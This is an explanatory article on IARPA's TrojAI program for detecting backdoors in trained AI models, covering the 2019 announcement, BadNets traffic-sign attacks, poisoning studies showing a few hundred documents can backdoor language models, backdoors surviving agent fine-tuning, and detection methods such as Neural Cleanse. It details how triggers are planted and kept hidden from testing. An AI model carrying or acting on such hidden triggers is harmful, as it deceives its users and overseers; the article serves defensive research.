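# The origins and stated goals of IARPA's TrojAI program

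## What threat did the TrojAI announcement describe?

TrojAI, short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence", was a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. It aimed to develop software that could detect whether someone had hidden a backdoor in a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. The U.S. Army Research Office, in partnership with IARPA, invited research proposals in its *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which explained the threat with the example of a stop sign.

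The example concerns an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers collect thousands of photographs and attach the correct label to each ("stop sign", "speed limit sign"), rather than writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. They feed the labeled photographs to a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. For each picture, the network outputs a probability for every category. A training algorithm compares that output with the label, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and goes through the whole collection many times. The engineers then measure accuracy on labeled pictures not used in training. If the accuracy is high enough, they deploy the model, for instance in a self-driving car.

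A network trained this way learns any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not a person would think it relevant. Suppose an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The ordinary stop signs are still labeled correctly, so the network still learns to recognize them. To fit the new pictures, it also learns to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The engineers' test pictures contain no stop signs with yellow squares, so the accuracy score doesn't reveal the problem, and the engineers install the model in the car. Later the attacker puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign. The model outputs "speed limit sign" and the car drives through the intersection.

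A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that someone deliberately puts in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here, the trigger is the sticky note. A trigger must be rare wherever the model normally operates, or the error would surface in testing or daily use and make people suspicious. For the same reason, the model should keep its usual accuracy on all other inputs. The attacker must also be able to control when the trigger appears, as with a sticky note, or predict when it will be present, as with some naturally occurring features. IARPA's *TrojAI* program page gives the example of a model that uses fatigues to distinguish possible soldiers from civilians, which an attacker trojans to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

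The Army Research Office distinguished trojans from data poisoning, by which it meant tampering with training data to make a model "just generally ineffective". A model that is bad at everything tends to fail the tests that a trojaned model passes. Most researchers now use "data poisoning" for any tampering with training data, including tampering that plants a trojan.

A trojan also differs from an adversarial example, an input that someone crafts to fool a model nobody tampered with during training. Kiran Karra, a research engineer quoted in Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, said that adversarial attacks happen after training, while trojans are inserted during it. The Army Research Office acknowledged that the resulting errors can look the same.

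### Ways in, and the obvious defenses

Mislabeled pictures are one of several ways a Trojan can get into a model. An attacker can also add training examples whose content is specially crafted but whose labels are correct, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. Someone with access to the trained model can change its weights directly. The user may also receive a bad model because the vendor or online repository is malicious, compromised or incompetent, or because somebody altered the file in storage or in transit. All these routes run through the AI supply chain, which consists of the outside data, pretrained models, vendors and storage that a finished model depends on.

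The obvious defenses are to secure the training data, clean it, and protect the finished model from tampering. The Army Research Office doubted that these would be enough because of how people build models. Developers rely on crowdsourced data sets with around a billion items, which nobody can realistically clean or monitor. Many also use transfer learning, which means adapting an already trained model to a new task, and a trojan in the original model can survive the adaptation. Users also often didn't train the model themselves. If they bought or downloaded it, they may have no data to clean, and protecting it from tampering helps only if it had no trojan when they received it. The program concentrated on inspecting the model itself because these users do have access to it.

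This is an argument that the defenses leave gaps, but they still have value. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), recommends careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin alongside other safeguards.

### The stop sign attack in practice

Researchers had already carried out the stop sign attack by the time of the announcement. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who hands the training of a model to an outside party and accepts the result if it scores well on pictures the user held back. The outside party is the attacker and controls the whole training process. The researchers used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three categories (stop, speed limit and warning). They pasted a small image, called a trigger, onto some of the signs, and tried three different triggers, each about the size of a Post-it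 note relative to the sign. They then relabeled the altered stop signs as speed limit signs and trained the network on the altered and unaltered images together.

| Model | Average accuracy, clean images | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs labeled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb image | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
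| Flower image | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages support the claim that a trojaned model passes ordinary tests. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on speed limit signs fell by twelve percentage points. A buyer who checked each category might have noticed the drop, but only by comparing the results with those of a model without the trojan, which buyers seldom have. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labeled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the attack can work on a physical object, but not how often it works.

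Gu and colleagues also tested whether the trojan survived transfer learning. Starting from a trojaned US model, they kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model was right on 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A Swedish model built from a clean US model was right on 70.2% of triggered signs, so the sticker alone does not explain the drop. An attacker who amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before handing over the US model could lower accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, though accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%. The trojan therefore persisted through retraining, as the Army Research Office warned two years later. But this experiment measured only a loss of accuracy, and did not show that an attacker could still make the adapted model give a chosen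 wrong answer.

The supply chain of the time had few safeguards against such an attacker. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained models, which had 39. They found 22 entries without a checksum, a short code that lets a downloader confirm that a file is unaltered. Another model's checksum did not match its file, probably because of an oversight, and none of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch.

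### How little poisoned data is enough

The Army Research Office went further than *BadNets* when it wrote in the announcement that "potentially just a few additional examples" could plant the trojan. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, *BadNets* had reported success with poisoned images making up 10% of the training set. At that rate, an attacker would need a hundred million poisoned items in a data set of a billion.

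Better evidence came from large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Studies of poisoning during pretraining, the first stage of that training, had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, bigger models are harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

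One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 made the backdoor work at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller data set. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. The announcement's "just a few" therefore now looks about right for simple behavior, provided the phrase can cover a few hundred examples.

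An attacker may gain little from this. Gibberish is an easy behavior to teach and does little damage, and Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behavior. It also argued that most attackers would find it harder to get any of their text into a training set than to get in enough of it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive the realistic fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product.

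A study from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic examined that last question in November 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used only clean data for the later training that turned the models into agents that type commands into a computer, but the backdoor survived. When the trigger was present, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of test cases, and on ordinary requests it never did. The researchers drew 32 answers for each test prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command, so the chance on a single run could be far lower. The share of poisoned text was also about 600 times what Souly and colleagues needed to make their largest model produce gibberish.

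Clean data does not reliably dilute a trojan and can sometimes make one stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the answers contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

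Their explanation is that the number task and the name always occur together in the poisoned set, so training ties the habit to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Ordinary conversation has no number task to bring the habit out. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, so only the name predicts the habit.

Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier. They added a white corner patch to 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. They then tested the patch on digits they had never poisoned. The classifier classified 9.8% of those as 7, and 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data. On the poisoned digits, the patch worked almost every time with or without the extra images, so the basic sticker attack does not require them.

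This adds a difficulty for the defender that the 2019 announcement did not mention. The Army Research Office thought data cleaning was impractical because there is too much data. Clarke and colleagues give a reason to doubt that cleaning would work even on a small batch. An auditor could read every example, train a trial model on the batch alone, find nothing, and still end up with a trojan after mixing the batch with clean data. Their language experiments used two small models and poisoned data they made themselves, and the effect required at least about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

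### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Tests of TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. This is fairly weak evidence that there are none, because attackers design trojans to escape notice and a search finds only what its detectors can recognize. Reese and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a guarantee of safety.

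Demonstrations, however, are plentiful. A Johns Hopkins researcher needed only hours to plant a backdoor in a copy of a popular vision model, which then classified people wearing the trigger as teddy bears. In the PoisonGPT project, researchers offered a tampered language model under a name easily mistaken for a legitimate one. Will Pearce showed at a security conference in 2023 that outsiders could buy expired web domains from which developers were still downloading parts of large training sets. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and model files can lead AI coding agents to run an attacker's code. The French-language article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that a researcher backdoored a freely downloadable model for less than $100.

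The confirmed incidents are of other kinds. Criminals do use model repositories, but they hide ordinary malware there, which is code inside the model's file that runs when someone loads it. This malware needs no trigger in the input, and the network's answers may be correct. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) examined 77,974 models from Hugging Face, the largest such repository today, and flagged 23 as suspicious. A separate study, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), found four real malware samples, one of which gave a remote attacker control of the victim's machine.

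Reese and colleagues also mention attempts to weaken Gmail's spam filter by gradually shifting what it treats as spam, which is data poisoning in the general sense, and an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Neither case involved a known trigger. The activists in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* use no known trigger either, and their declared aim is to make the models useless.

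Two reports describe something closer to a real trojan, but both offer little evidence. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an April 2026 entry in an incident database, refers to a covert trade in putting false data and backdoors into large models, but its summary is machine-written and gives only a broad description. The security company Lakera reports that typing one social media handle was enough to switch off the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4. Lakera says the likely cause is that the training data was full of posts from X in which people shared tricks for getting around such safeguards. If so, the model acquired a working trigger that nobody planted deliberately.

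## How did TrojAI begin, and why did an intelligence agency fund it?

When IARPA proposed TrojAI in December 2018, researchers had demonstrated trojans in the laboratory, but nobody had reported an adversary using one. IARPA often funds work on problems at that stage. The US government created the agency in 2007, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to pay for research that may well fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, the agency passes its results to the intelligence agencies and leaves deployment to them.

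In a 2023 Statecraft interview, *How to Predict the Future*, Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, described how the agency chooses programs. IARPA works much like the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its Pentagon counterpart. IARPA hires program managers for their technical knowledge and appetite for risk, and each has to devise a program and defend it through several rounds of review. Reviewers ask what the program would do, how people handle the problem today, who would care if it worked, what it would cost and how IARPA could tell whether it was succeeding. Matheny thought a suitable program had between a 5% and a 50% chance of success.

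Under Matheny, IARPA also began asking how long another country would need to turn a technology into a weapon, and whether the US would regret having developed it if someone stole it. A trojan detector is a fairly easy case, because a thief would mostly gain a way to protect their own models, though they could also use it to check whether a new trojan escapes detection.

After approval, the same manager runs the program. According to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, the manager sets the goals, test criteria and milestones, and manages the contracts and money. Managers serve terms of roughly three to five years, the length of a typical program, so a program can continue after the person who started it leaves, as TrojAI did. Jeff Alstott was its first manager, and by 2024 Kristopher Reese was running it.

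### From draft to start

After circulating a draft, IARPA invited research for TrojAI through a broad agency announcement, a US government notice that states a problem and asks researchers to propose solutions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2018 | IARPA posts the draft, IARPA-BAA-19-03 |
| January 4, 2019 | Comments on the draft due |
| February 26, 2019 | Proposers' day in the Washington area |
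| May 2, 2019 | Army Research Office issues the final announcement, W911NF-19-S-0012 |
| May 31, 2019 | Concept papers due |
| July 25, 2019 | Full proposals due, by invitation only |
| 2020 | Work begins |

IARPA asked for criticism of the draft and was not yet accepting proposals. It promised to consider the comments but did not expect to publish replies, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* (2018). The draft already contained the program's main outline, including a planned length of about 24 months, which Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) reported. IARPA later made a small change to the stop sign example. In the draft, it wrote that "just a few additional examples" could plant the trojan, and in the final version it added "potentially" before that phrase.

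At a proposers' day, program managers present their plans to possible bidders, usually before the final announcement, according to MeriTalk's *IARPA Sets Proposers’ Day Session for Two AI-Related Programs*. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019) described TrojAI's as a daylong session that people could also join by telephone. Reese and colleagues write that IARPA first announced TrojAI to potential performers there, but the draft had already been public for more than eleven weeks.

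The final announcement has an Army number because the U.S. Army Research Office, which funds basic research for the Army, formally issued it "in partnership with" IARPA. Cliff Wang was the program manager for the Army Research Office, and Alstott was the program manager for IARPA. An Army contracting office handled the awards, which could be contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Companies, nonprofits and universities could apply, including foreign universities. This flexibility may be why IARPA worked through the Army, but that is an inference from the announcement's terms.

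Applicants first sent in a concept paper with no more than three pages of technical content. Only those with the highest-rated papers could submit a full proposal. The Army Research Office planned to give these applicants each other's contact details and concept papers, without the budgets, so that groups could combine their bids. Concept papers were due 29 days after the final announcement, though anyone who had read the draft had almost six months to think about the problem.

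TrojAI was announced in 2019, which IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives as the launch year. Work officially started in 2020, according to Reese and colleagues and SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. IARPA later extended the program beyond its planned two years.

IARPA ran TrojAI openly, though it could have done the work in secret. It released data sets to the public, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, hosted a public leaderboard. Matheny told Statecraft that IARPA weighed the pros and cons of secrecy before starting any program, including whether the researchers it needed worked in universities, where most people have no security clearance. That probably counted in favor of an open TrojAI, though Matheny was describing IARPA's general practice.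 Reese and colleagues describe the openness as a deliberate choice to involve researchers around the world, because attackers keep inventing new methods.

### Jeff Alstott

Alstott's background was in science rather than computer security. According to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a conference biography, he wrote his doctorate at the University of Cambridge on complex networks. He has published research on animal behavior, computational neuroscience, statistical methods and the forecasting of science and technology. He had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the World Bank and the University of Chicago.

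In December 2020, IARPA listed him as manager of TrojAI and two other programs, FOCUS and DIVA. FOCUS studied how analysts can better judge what would have happened if past events had gone differently. DIVA developed software that recognizes activities in video. He later held technology posts in two White House offices, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then became founding director of a technology and security center at the research organization RAND.

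His interest in forecasting may have influenced TrojAI's design. Detectors had to give a probability that a model contained a trojan, and the test team would score those probabilities much like a forecaster's predictions. But the Army Research Office's stated reason for the scoring rule was that machine learning researchers already knew it well.

### The reasons IARPA gave

Alstott presumably had to argue for TrojAI inside IARPA, since that is how the agency approves programs. The public reasons for funding it come mainly from the announcement and from Stacey Dixon, who became IARPA's director in September 2018. The draft appeared about three months later, so the idea may date from Matheny's time, but this is a guess based on the dates.

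The announcement's argument rested on the insecurity of the AI supply chain, and Dixon gave an example of IARPA's own exposure to that risk. In The Cipher Brief's *Seeking the Security Flaws in Booming Technologies*, an interview before a conference in March 2019, she said IARPA was building on an algorithm that had "a data set that we didn't own". IARPA therefore needed to know about any trojans before they did harm. She did not name the algorithm or say that anyone had found a trojan in it.

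She also expected the exposure to grow, saying in the same interview that the whole world was going to depend on such algorithms. In April she told a conference in Arlington, Virginia, that people would rely on AI much more and that IARPA wanted to reduce the vulnerabilities it already knew about. Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019), which reported the speech, described TrojAI as a way to warn when someone has tampered with training data. TrojAI would do this only indirectly, because its detectors would never have access to the data.

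Intelligence agencies had their own reason to depend on AI. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019) summarizes a workshop on attacks against machine learning that began four days after IARPA posted the TrojAI draft. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for the workshop. David Isaacson, who spoke for that office, said there was more digital information available than the intelligence community's people could vet and process. He was not talking about TrojAI, but if software processes material that no analyst has time to look at, nobody may notice when a trojan makes it give a wrong answer.

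IARPA's own example of an intelligence target is a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, with a military patch as its trigger. Unlike in the stop sign attack, the attacker does not have to plant an unusual object at the scene, because soldiers already wear patches. An army also decides which patches its soldiers wear and when, so it could make the software classify its troops as civilians during one operation and leave it working normally the rest of the time.

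The attack IARPA describes has a flaw, though. Patches are common on uniforms, so a model that misclassified everyone with a patch would probably fail on many ordinary test pictures of soldiers. A real attacker would need a particular patch that rarely appears in those pictures. The example is also hypothetical, and the Army Research Office used the traffic sign instead in the technical part of the 2019 announcement. Still, IARPA probably had military and intelligence uses like this in mind from the beginning. It says on its program page that detecting trojans will reduce the risk of AI failing during "mission critical tasks", but it doesn't name any system then in use.

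### What other programs covered

Dixon's other reason was that few people were working on the problem. She told The Cipher Brief that IARPA had found vulnerabilities in AI that it "didn't see others in the community investing in", and she made a similar point in April.

In September 2019, Matheny, who by then ran a think tank at Georgetown University, said that less than 1% of AI research and development funding went to security, according to C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019). The article gives no source for the figure. Matheny compared the situation to the expensive work of adding security to computer systems designed in the 1980s or earlier. He named three main kinds of attack: adversarial examples, trojans and model inversion, which means working backward from a trained model to recover information about its training data.

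IARPA posted a draft announcement for its second AI security program, Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS), on December 11, 2018, four days after the TrojAI draft, and presented both programs at the same proposers' day. SAILS covered two kinds of attack, model inversion and membership inference. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* (2018) gives an example of model inversion in which an attacker reconstructs features of a person's face from a facial recognition model. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Researchers would look for ways to build or train models that don't leak such information, while keeping them accurate and fast. IARPA expected the program to run from November 2019 to December 2021.

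The intelligence community has an interest in this too. Matheny warned that a model trained on classified data needs the same protection as the most highly classified data in its training set. SAILS would therefore help an agency that trains a model on its own classified data, while TrojAI was for an agency that receives a model from someone else and doesn't know what data it was trained on.

DARPA's program was broader than TrojAI. In its announcement, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, dated February 12, 2019, DARPA asked for defenses against attacks that manipulate a machine learning system's inputs. It planned 48 months of work, twice as long as TrojAI. DARPA thought existing defenses were too narrow, since each tended to stop only particular attacks, and it refused to fund research aimed solely at more defenses of that kind. It wanted a theory of why the systems are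 vulnerable, general defenses based on that theory, and realistic scenarios for testing them. Most of the attacks it described were adversarial examples, but poisoned training data was also in scope.

About a month before Dixon's March interview, DARPA had offered money for work on data poisoning, which is one way to plant a trojan. Academics were also studying the problem. The Army Research Office cited four recent papers on detecting trojans, though it judged that none of their methods solved its problem. If by "the community" Dixon meant the intelligence community, DARPA's program doesn't contradict her claim, because DARPA belongs to the Defense Department. If she meant government research in general, she overstated the gap.

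IARPA also may not have measured the gap carefully. Matheny told Statecraft that the standard review questions did not cover whether the work would get done without IARPA, and that the office tended not to assess other funders rigorously. Still, TrojAI's particular task was less crowded than AI security as a whole. GARD concentrated on making systems resist attack, which helps whoever builds or operates them, and did not set out to give buyers a tool for judging whether a finished model contained a trojan. Kiran Karra of Johns Hopkins APL said in 2020 that trojans were still getting less attention than attacks on models after training, though APL was part of TrojAI's test team.

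Federal planners treated TrojAI, SAILS and GARD as complementary, listing them together in 2019 as defenses against different kinds of attack on AI.

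## What did the 2019 announcement ask researchers to build?

The U.S. Army Research Office asked for software that would inspect a finished AI model without human involvement and output the probability that the model contains a trojan.

The detector would receive roughly what a customer has after buying or commissioning a model, including the weights, the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the source code and the compiled program. It could also run the model on data and observe the answers. It might get a few clean examples, such as pictures of traffic signs with no trigger on them. The models would be classifiers with only a few categories, and would be about as accurate as a person or better. The Army Research Office compared the first task to recognizing German traffic signs, but warned bidders not to assume that the models would use any public data set.

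The performers (the companies, universities and institutes that won funding) would deliver each detector in a container, which packages a program with the other software it needs. An independent test and evaluation team would then run it on sequestered models, which the performers never saw. Reese and colleagues explain that if performers had been given the test models, they could have solved some of them by hand, defeating the purpose of an automated tool.

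### Methods the announcement ruled out

Researchers could not examine the model's training data or training logs, or check whether the model exactly matched a copy known to be clean. Both rules fit the position of a buyer who has only the model. A buyer with a clean copy could use that instead. The method also had to work without information about how the attacker had planted the trojan.

People could help train a detector, but it had to produce its answer without human help. The Army Research Office thought that tools for visualizing or explaining a model's decisions might be useful, but a system that showed an analyst the explanation and left the decision to them would not qualify.

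Brute-force search was also out of scope. A brute-force detector would add every possible trigger to a clean picture and check whether the model's output changed. The Army Research Office planned to make this impractical by allowing a huge range of triggers. In the first stage, they would be single-colored polygons with up to 12 sides. A standard digital image can show about 16.8 million colors, and a detector would have about 14 minutes per model, so trying just one polygon in one position in every color would take more than 19,000 tests a second. Smarter searches were in scope. They could skip most of these tests, since a model that responds to one shade of yellow probably responds to similar shades.

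Finally, performers were not to invent new trojans, including ones designed to evade detection. The tests could include any attack that other researchers published before or during the program. The detectors' code was supposed to be public, so a real attacker could study it and design a trojan to evade detection, but the tests would cover that trojan only if someone outside the program published it.

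### Not a search of the training data

Some press accounts described a different product. FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks* reported that TrojAI would detect triggers placed in training data, but later correctly described inspecting an AI system after training. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) described a warning system for compromised training data, and IARPA posted an excerpt of that article on its website.

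Dixon had encouraged this reading in her April 2019 speech. According to Federal News Network, she asked how people would know about "these kinds of triggers in your training data". But in the same sentence she also mentioned taking the algorithms that come out of training and using them for something else, and TrojAI would inspect those algorithms. Searching the data would also miss a trojan that someone planted by editing the weights.

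The program did not change direction between the December 2018 draft and the final announcement. The draft, quoted in FedTech's *Intelligence Community Searches for Ways to Protect AI from Tampering* (2019), focused on the case "where the AI is already trained". The final version has "where the complete AI is already in the would-be users' hands", which puts more emphasis on users who did not train the model themselves. Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI*, which covered the final announcement, correctly described software that inspects the AI. Reese and colleagues confirm that finding poisoned data was outside the initial scope, although the program later explored it to a limited extent.

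### Why the existing detection methods were not enough

The four detection papers that the Army Research Office cited, all from 2018 and 2019, described three kinds of method.

One kind of backdoor detector looks for poisoned examples in the training data, as in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). A trained network turns each picture into internal numbers, called activations, before it gives an answer. Pictures that the network puts in the same class for different reasons, such as real speed limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square, may form separate clusters. TrojAI's detectors could not use this method because they would not have the training data.

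Another kind of method, which included SentiNet, checks whether a particular input contains a trigger. That requires an input with the trigger in it, and TrojAI would not supply one. The Army Research Office suggested that a detector might generate possible triggers and test them this way.

The closest match was *Neural Cleanse*, a method by Wang, Yao and colleagues for a user who has a finished model and some clean pictures. It relies on the shortcut that a trojan creates. A small sticker is enough to make a trojaned model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, whereas normally a large part of the picture would have to change. The method therefore works out, for each class, the smallest change that would make the model put every picture in that class.

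The change has two parts: a pattern Δ, which gives the new colors, and a mask m, which gives the strength of the pattern at each pixel, from 0 (leave the pixel alone) to 1 (replace it). The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original. An optimization algorithm adjusts m and Δ to minimize

(classification error for the chosen class) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

The first term is small when the altered pictures are classified as the chosen class, and the second is small when the change covers little of the picture. The number λ sets the balance between them. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures were classified as the chosen class. They repeated the search for every class, then looked for unusually small masks by measuring how far each mask size was from the median and dividing by the typical distance. They counted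 a class as trojaned if its mask was small and the result was above 2.

All six trojaned models they tested scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. But in four of the six, the trigger was a white square that always covered the same pixels in the bottom right corner. The Army Research Office objected that a sticky note on a real sign appears in different parts of the picture, at different angles and in different light, so no fixed set of pixels describes it. The announcement called this a trigger in "feature space" instead of "pixel space".

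The objection was reasonable, but one of the *Neural Cleanse* experiments suggests that a pixel search might still catch some movable triggers. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic sign model to respond to a white square in any of nine positions. A single run of their method found only one of the nine, but that is enough to show that the model has a trojan. A tilted or shaded sticker would be harder to find. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) supported the broader concern. It found that existing methods of this type assumed a fixed pattern and failed on feature-space triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image, though that is a more extreme case than a sticky note.

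*Neural Cleanse* also missed large triggers, because the mask for the trojaned class was then no smaller than the masks for the other classes. In a traffic sign model with 43 classes, it failed once the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% in a model with ten classes, and Wang and colleagues explain that large triggers are generally harder to find when there are fewer classes. This mattered for TrojAI, which would start with five classes and triggers covering up to a quarter of the object.

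Speed was also a problem for large models. Wang and colleagues put a full analysis of 2,622 classes at up to 17 days for their largest models, or about nine minutes per class. At that rate, five classes would take 47 minutes, more than three times what TrojAI allowed. Smaller models took about 15 seconds per class, which would be well within the limit.

### The log score and the target

The Army Research Office chose to score detectors with the log score, also called cross-entropy. For a single model, the score is

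−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the detector's probability that the model has a trojan, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. One of the two terms is always zero, so the score is just minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the truth. Lower is better. A detector that gives the truth 99% scores 0.01, one that gives it 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.61. A detector that is certain and wrong scores infinity.

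This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a detector gets the best expected score by outputting the probability that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a 70% chance of a trojan, a detector that outputs 70% has an expected score of 0.61. Outputting 99% instead worsens the expected score to 1.39, which is twice as bad as always outputting 50%.

The goal in every stage was to halve the score from random guessing, where 0 is a perfect score. Guessing here means assigning every model the same probability of having a trojan, equal to the overall share of models that have one. If half the models have trojans, guessing scores 0.693 and the target is 0.347. If 2% have them, guessing scores 0.098 and the target is 0.049.

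An average of 0.347 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.71 on the truth, since the score averages logarithms. A detector could therefore meet the target by assigning 71% probability to the correct answer for every model. Among 100 models, a single error made with 99% confidence adds about 0.046 to the average. A detector that was always 99% confident could make at most seven errors and still meet the target. At 90% confidence, it could make ten.

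When trojans are rare, a detector could meet the target without identifying any trojaned model with confidence. A detector that assigned a 50% probability of being trojaned to every trojaned model, and 3.5% to every clean one, would score just under 0.049.

These targets were for moving to the next stage, and they were too low for deciding whether to deploy a model in a car or a weapon. A user told that a model was 71% likely to be clean would still have good reason to worry. The log score also combines missed trojans and false alarms in one number, though their consequences for a user may be very different.

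If detection went well, the test team might also ask which class the trojan turned into which other class. With N classes there are N × (N − 1) possibilities, or 20 for five classes. The detector would give a probability for each, and the test team would again use the log score.

### The first stage and what might follow

In the first stage, performers would get about 1,000 reference models for developing their detectors. Each model would be labeled as trojaned or clean, and performers would also be told the triggers and the affected classes. The test team would hold back another 100 models made by the same process, half of them trojaned. Each trojaned model would have its own trigger.

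All the models would sort images into the same five classes, using at least three types of network. The trigger would be a polygon at one particular place on the object, covering 2% to 25% of its surface, and it would cause the model to put images from every class into a single wrong class. As in the stop sign example, the attackers would alter training images and give them false labels. For each model, the detector would get 100 clean examples per class.

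The detector had 24 hours to process the whole set on a machine with a single high-end graphics processor. That allowed 14.4 minutes per model, or 86 seconds once the number of test models rose to 1,000. The detector could process models in parallel, but it had to classify each one separately, without using information from the other test models. These limits applied only to the test, and performers could use as much computing power as they liked to build the detector.

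The Army Research Office gave six examples of possible stages:

| Stage | Reference models | Test models | Classes | Clean examples per class | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, 50% trojaned | 100, 50% trojaned | 5 | 100 | Images |
| 2 | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 5 | 2 | Images |
| 3 | 3, none trojaned | 1,000, 50% trojaned | 5 | 1 | Images |
| 4 | 1,000, 50% trojaned | 1,000, 50% trojaned | 10 | 1 for most, 0 for some | Not given |
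| 5 | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 5 | 5 | Audio |
| 6 | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 1,000, 2% trojaned | 5 | 5 | Text |

With the 1,000 labeled models in stage 1, a performer could fairly easily train a neural network to tell trojaned models from clean ones. Stage 2 would provide only 20 trojaned examples and stage 3 would provide none, so performers would have to design detectors using some prior idea of what a trojan looks like.

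Making trojans rare also makes the test more like a buyer's situation, where most models are presumably clean. Evidence that justifies a 71% probability of a trojan when half of all models have one justifies a probability of less than 5% when only 2% do.

Later stages could also include multicolored triggers with complex shapes, or several trojans that switched particular classes. Adding audio and text would also add recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. If detection worked for classification in general, the program might move on to models that answer questions or play games. The Army Research Office did not expect the method of planting a trojan to affect detection much, but it kept the option of testing other methods if this proved wrong.

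Each later stage would begin only when the performers met the target for the one before it, so the program could have had one stage or many.

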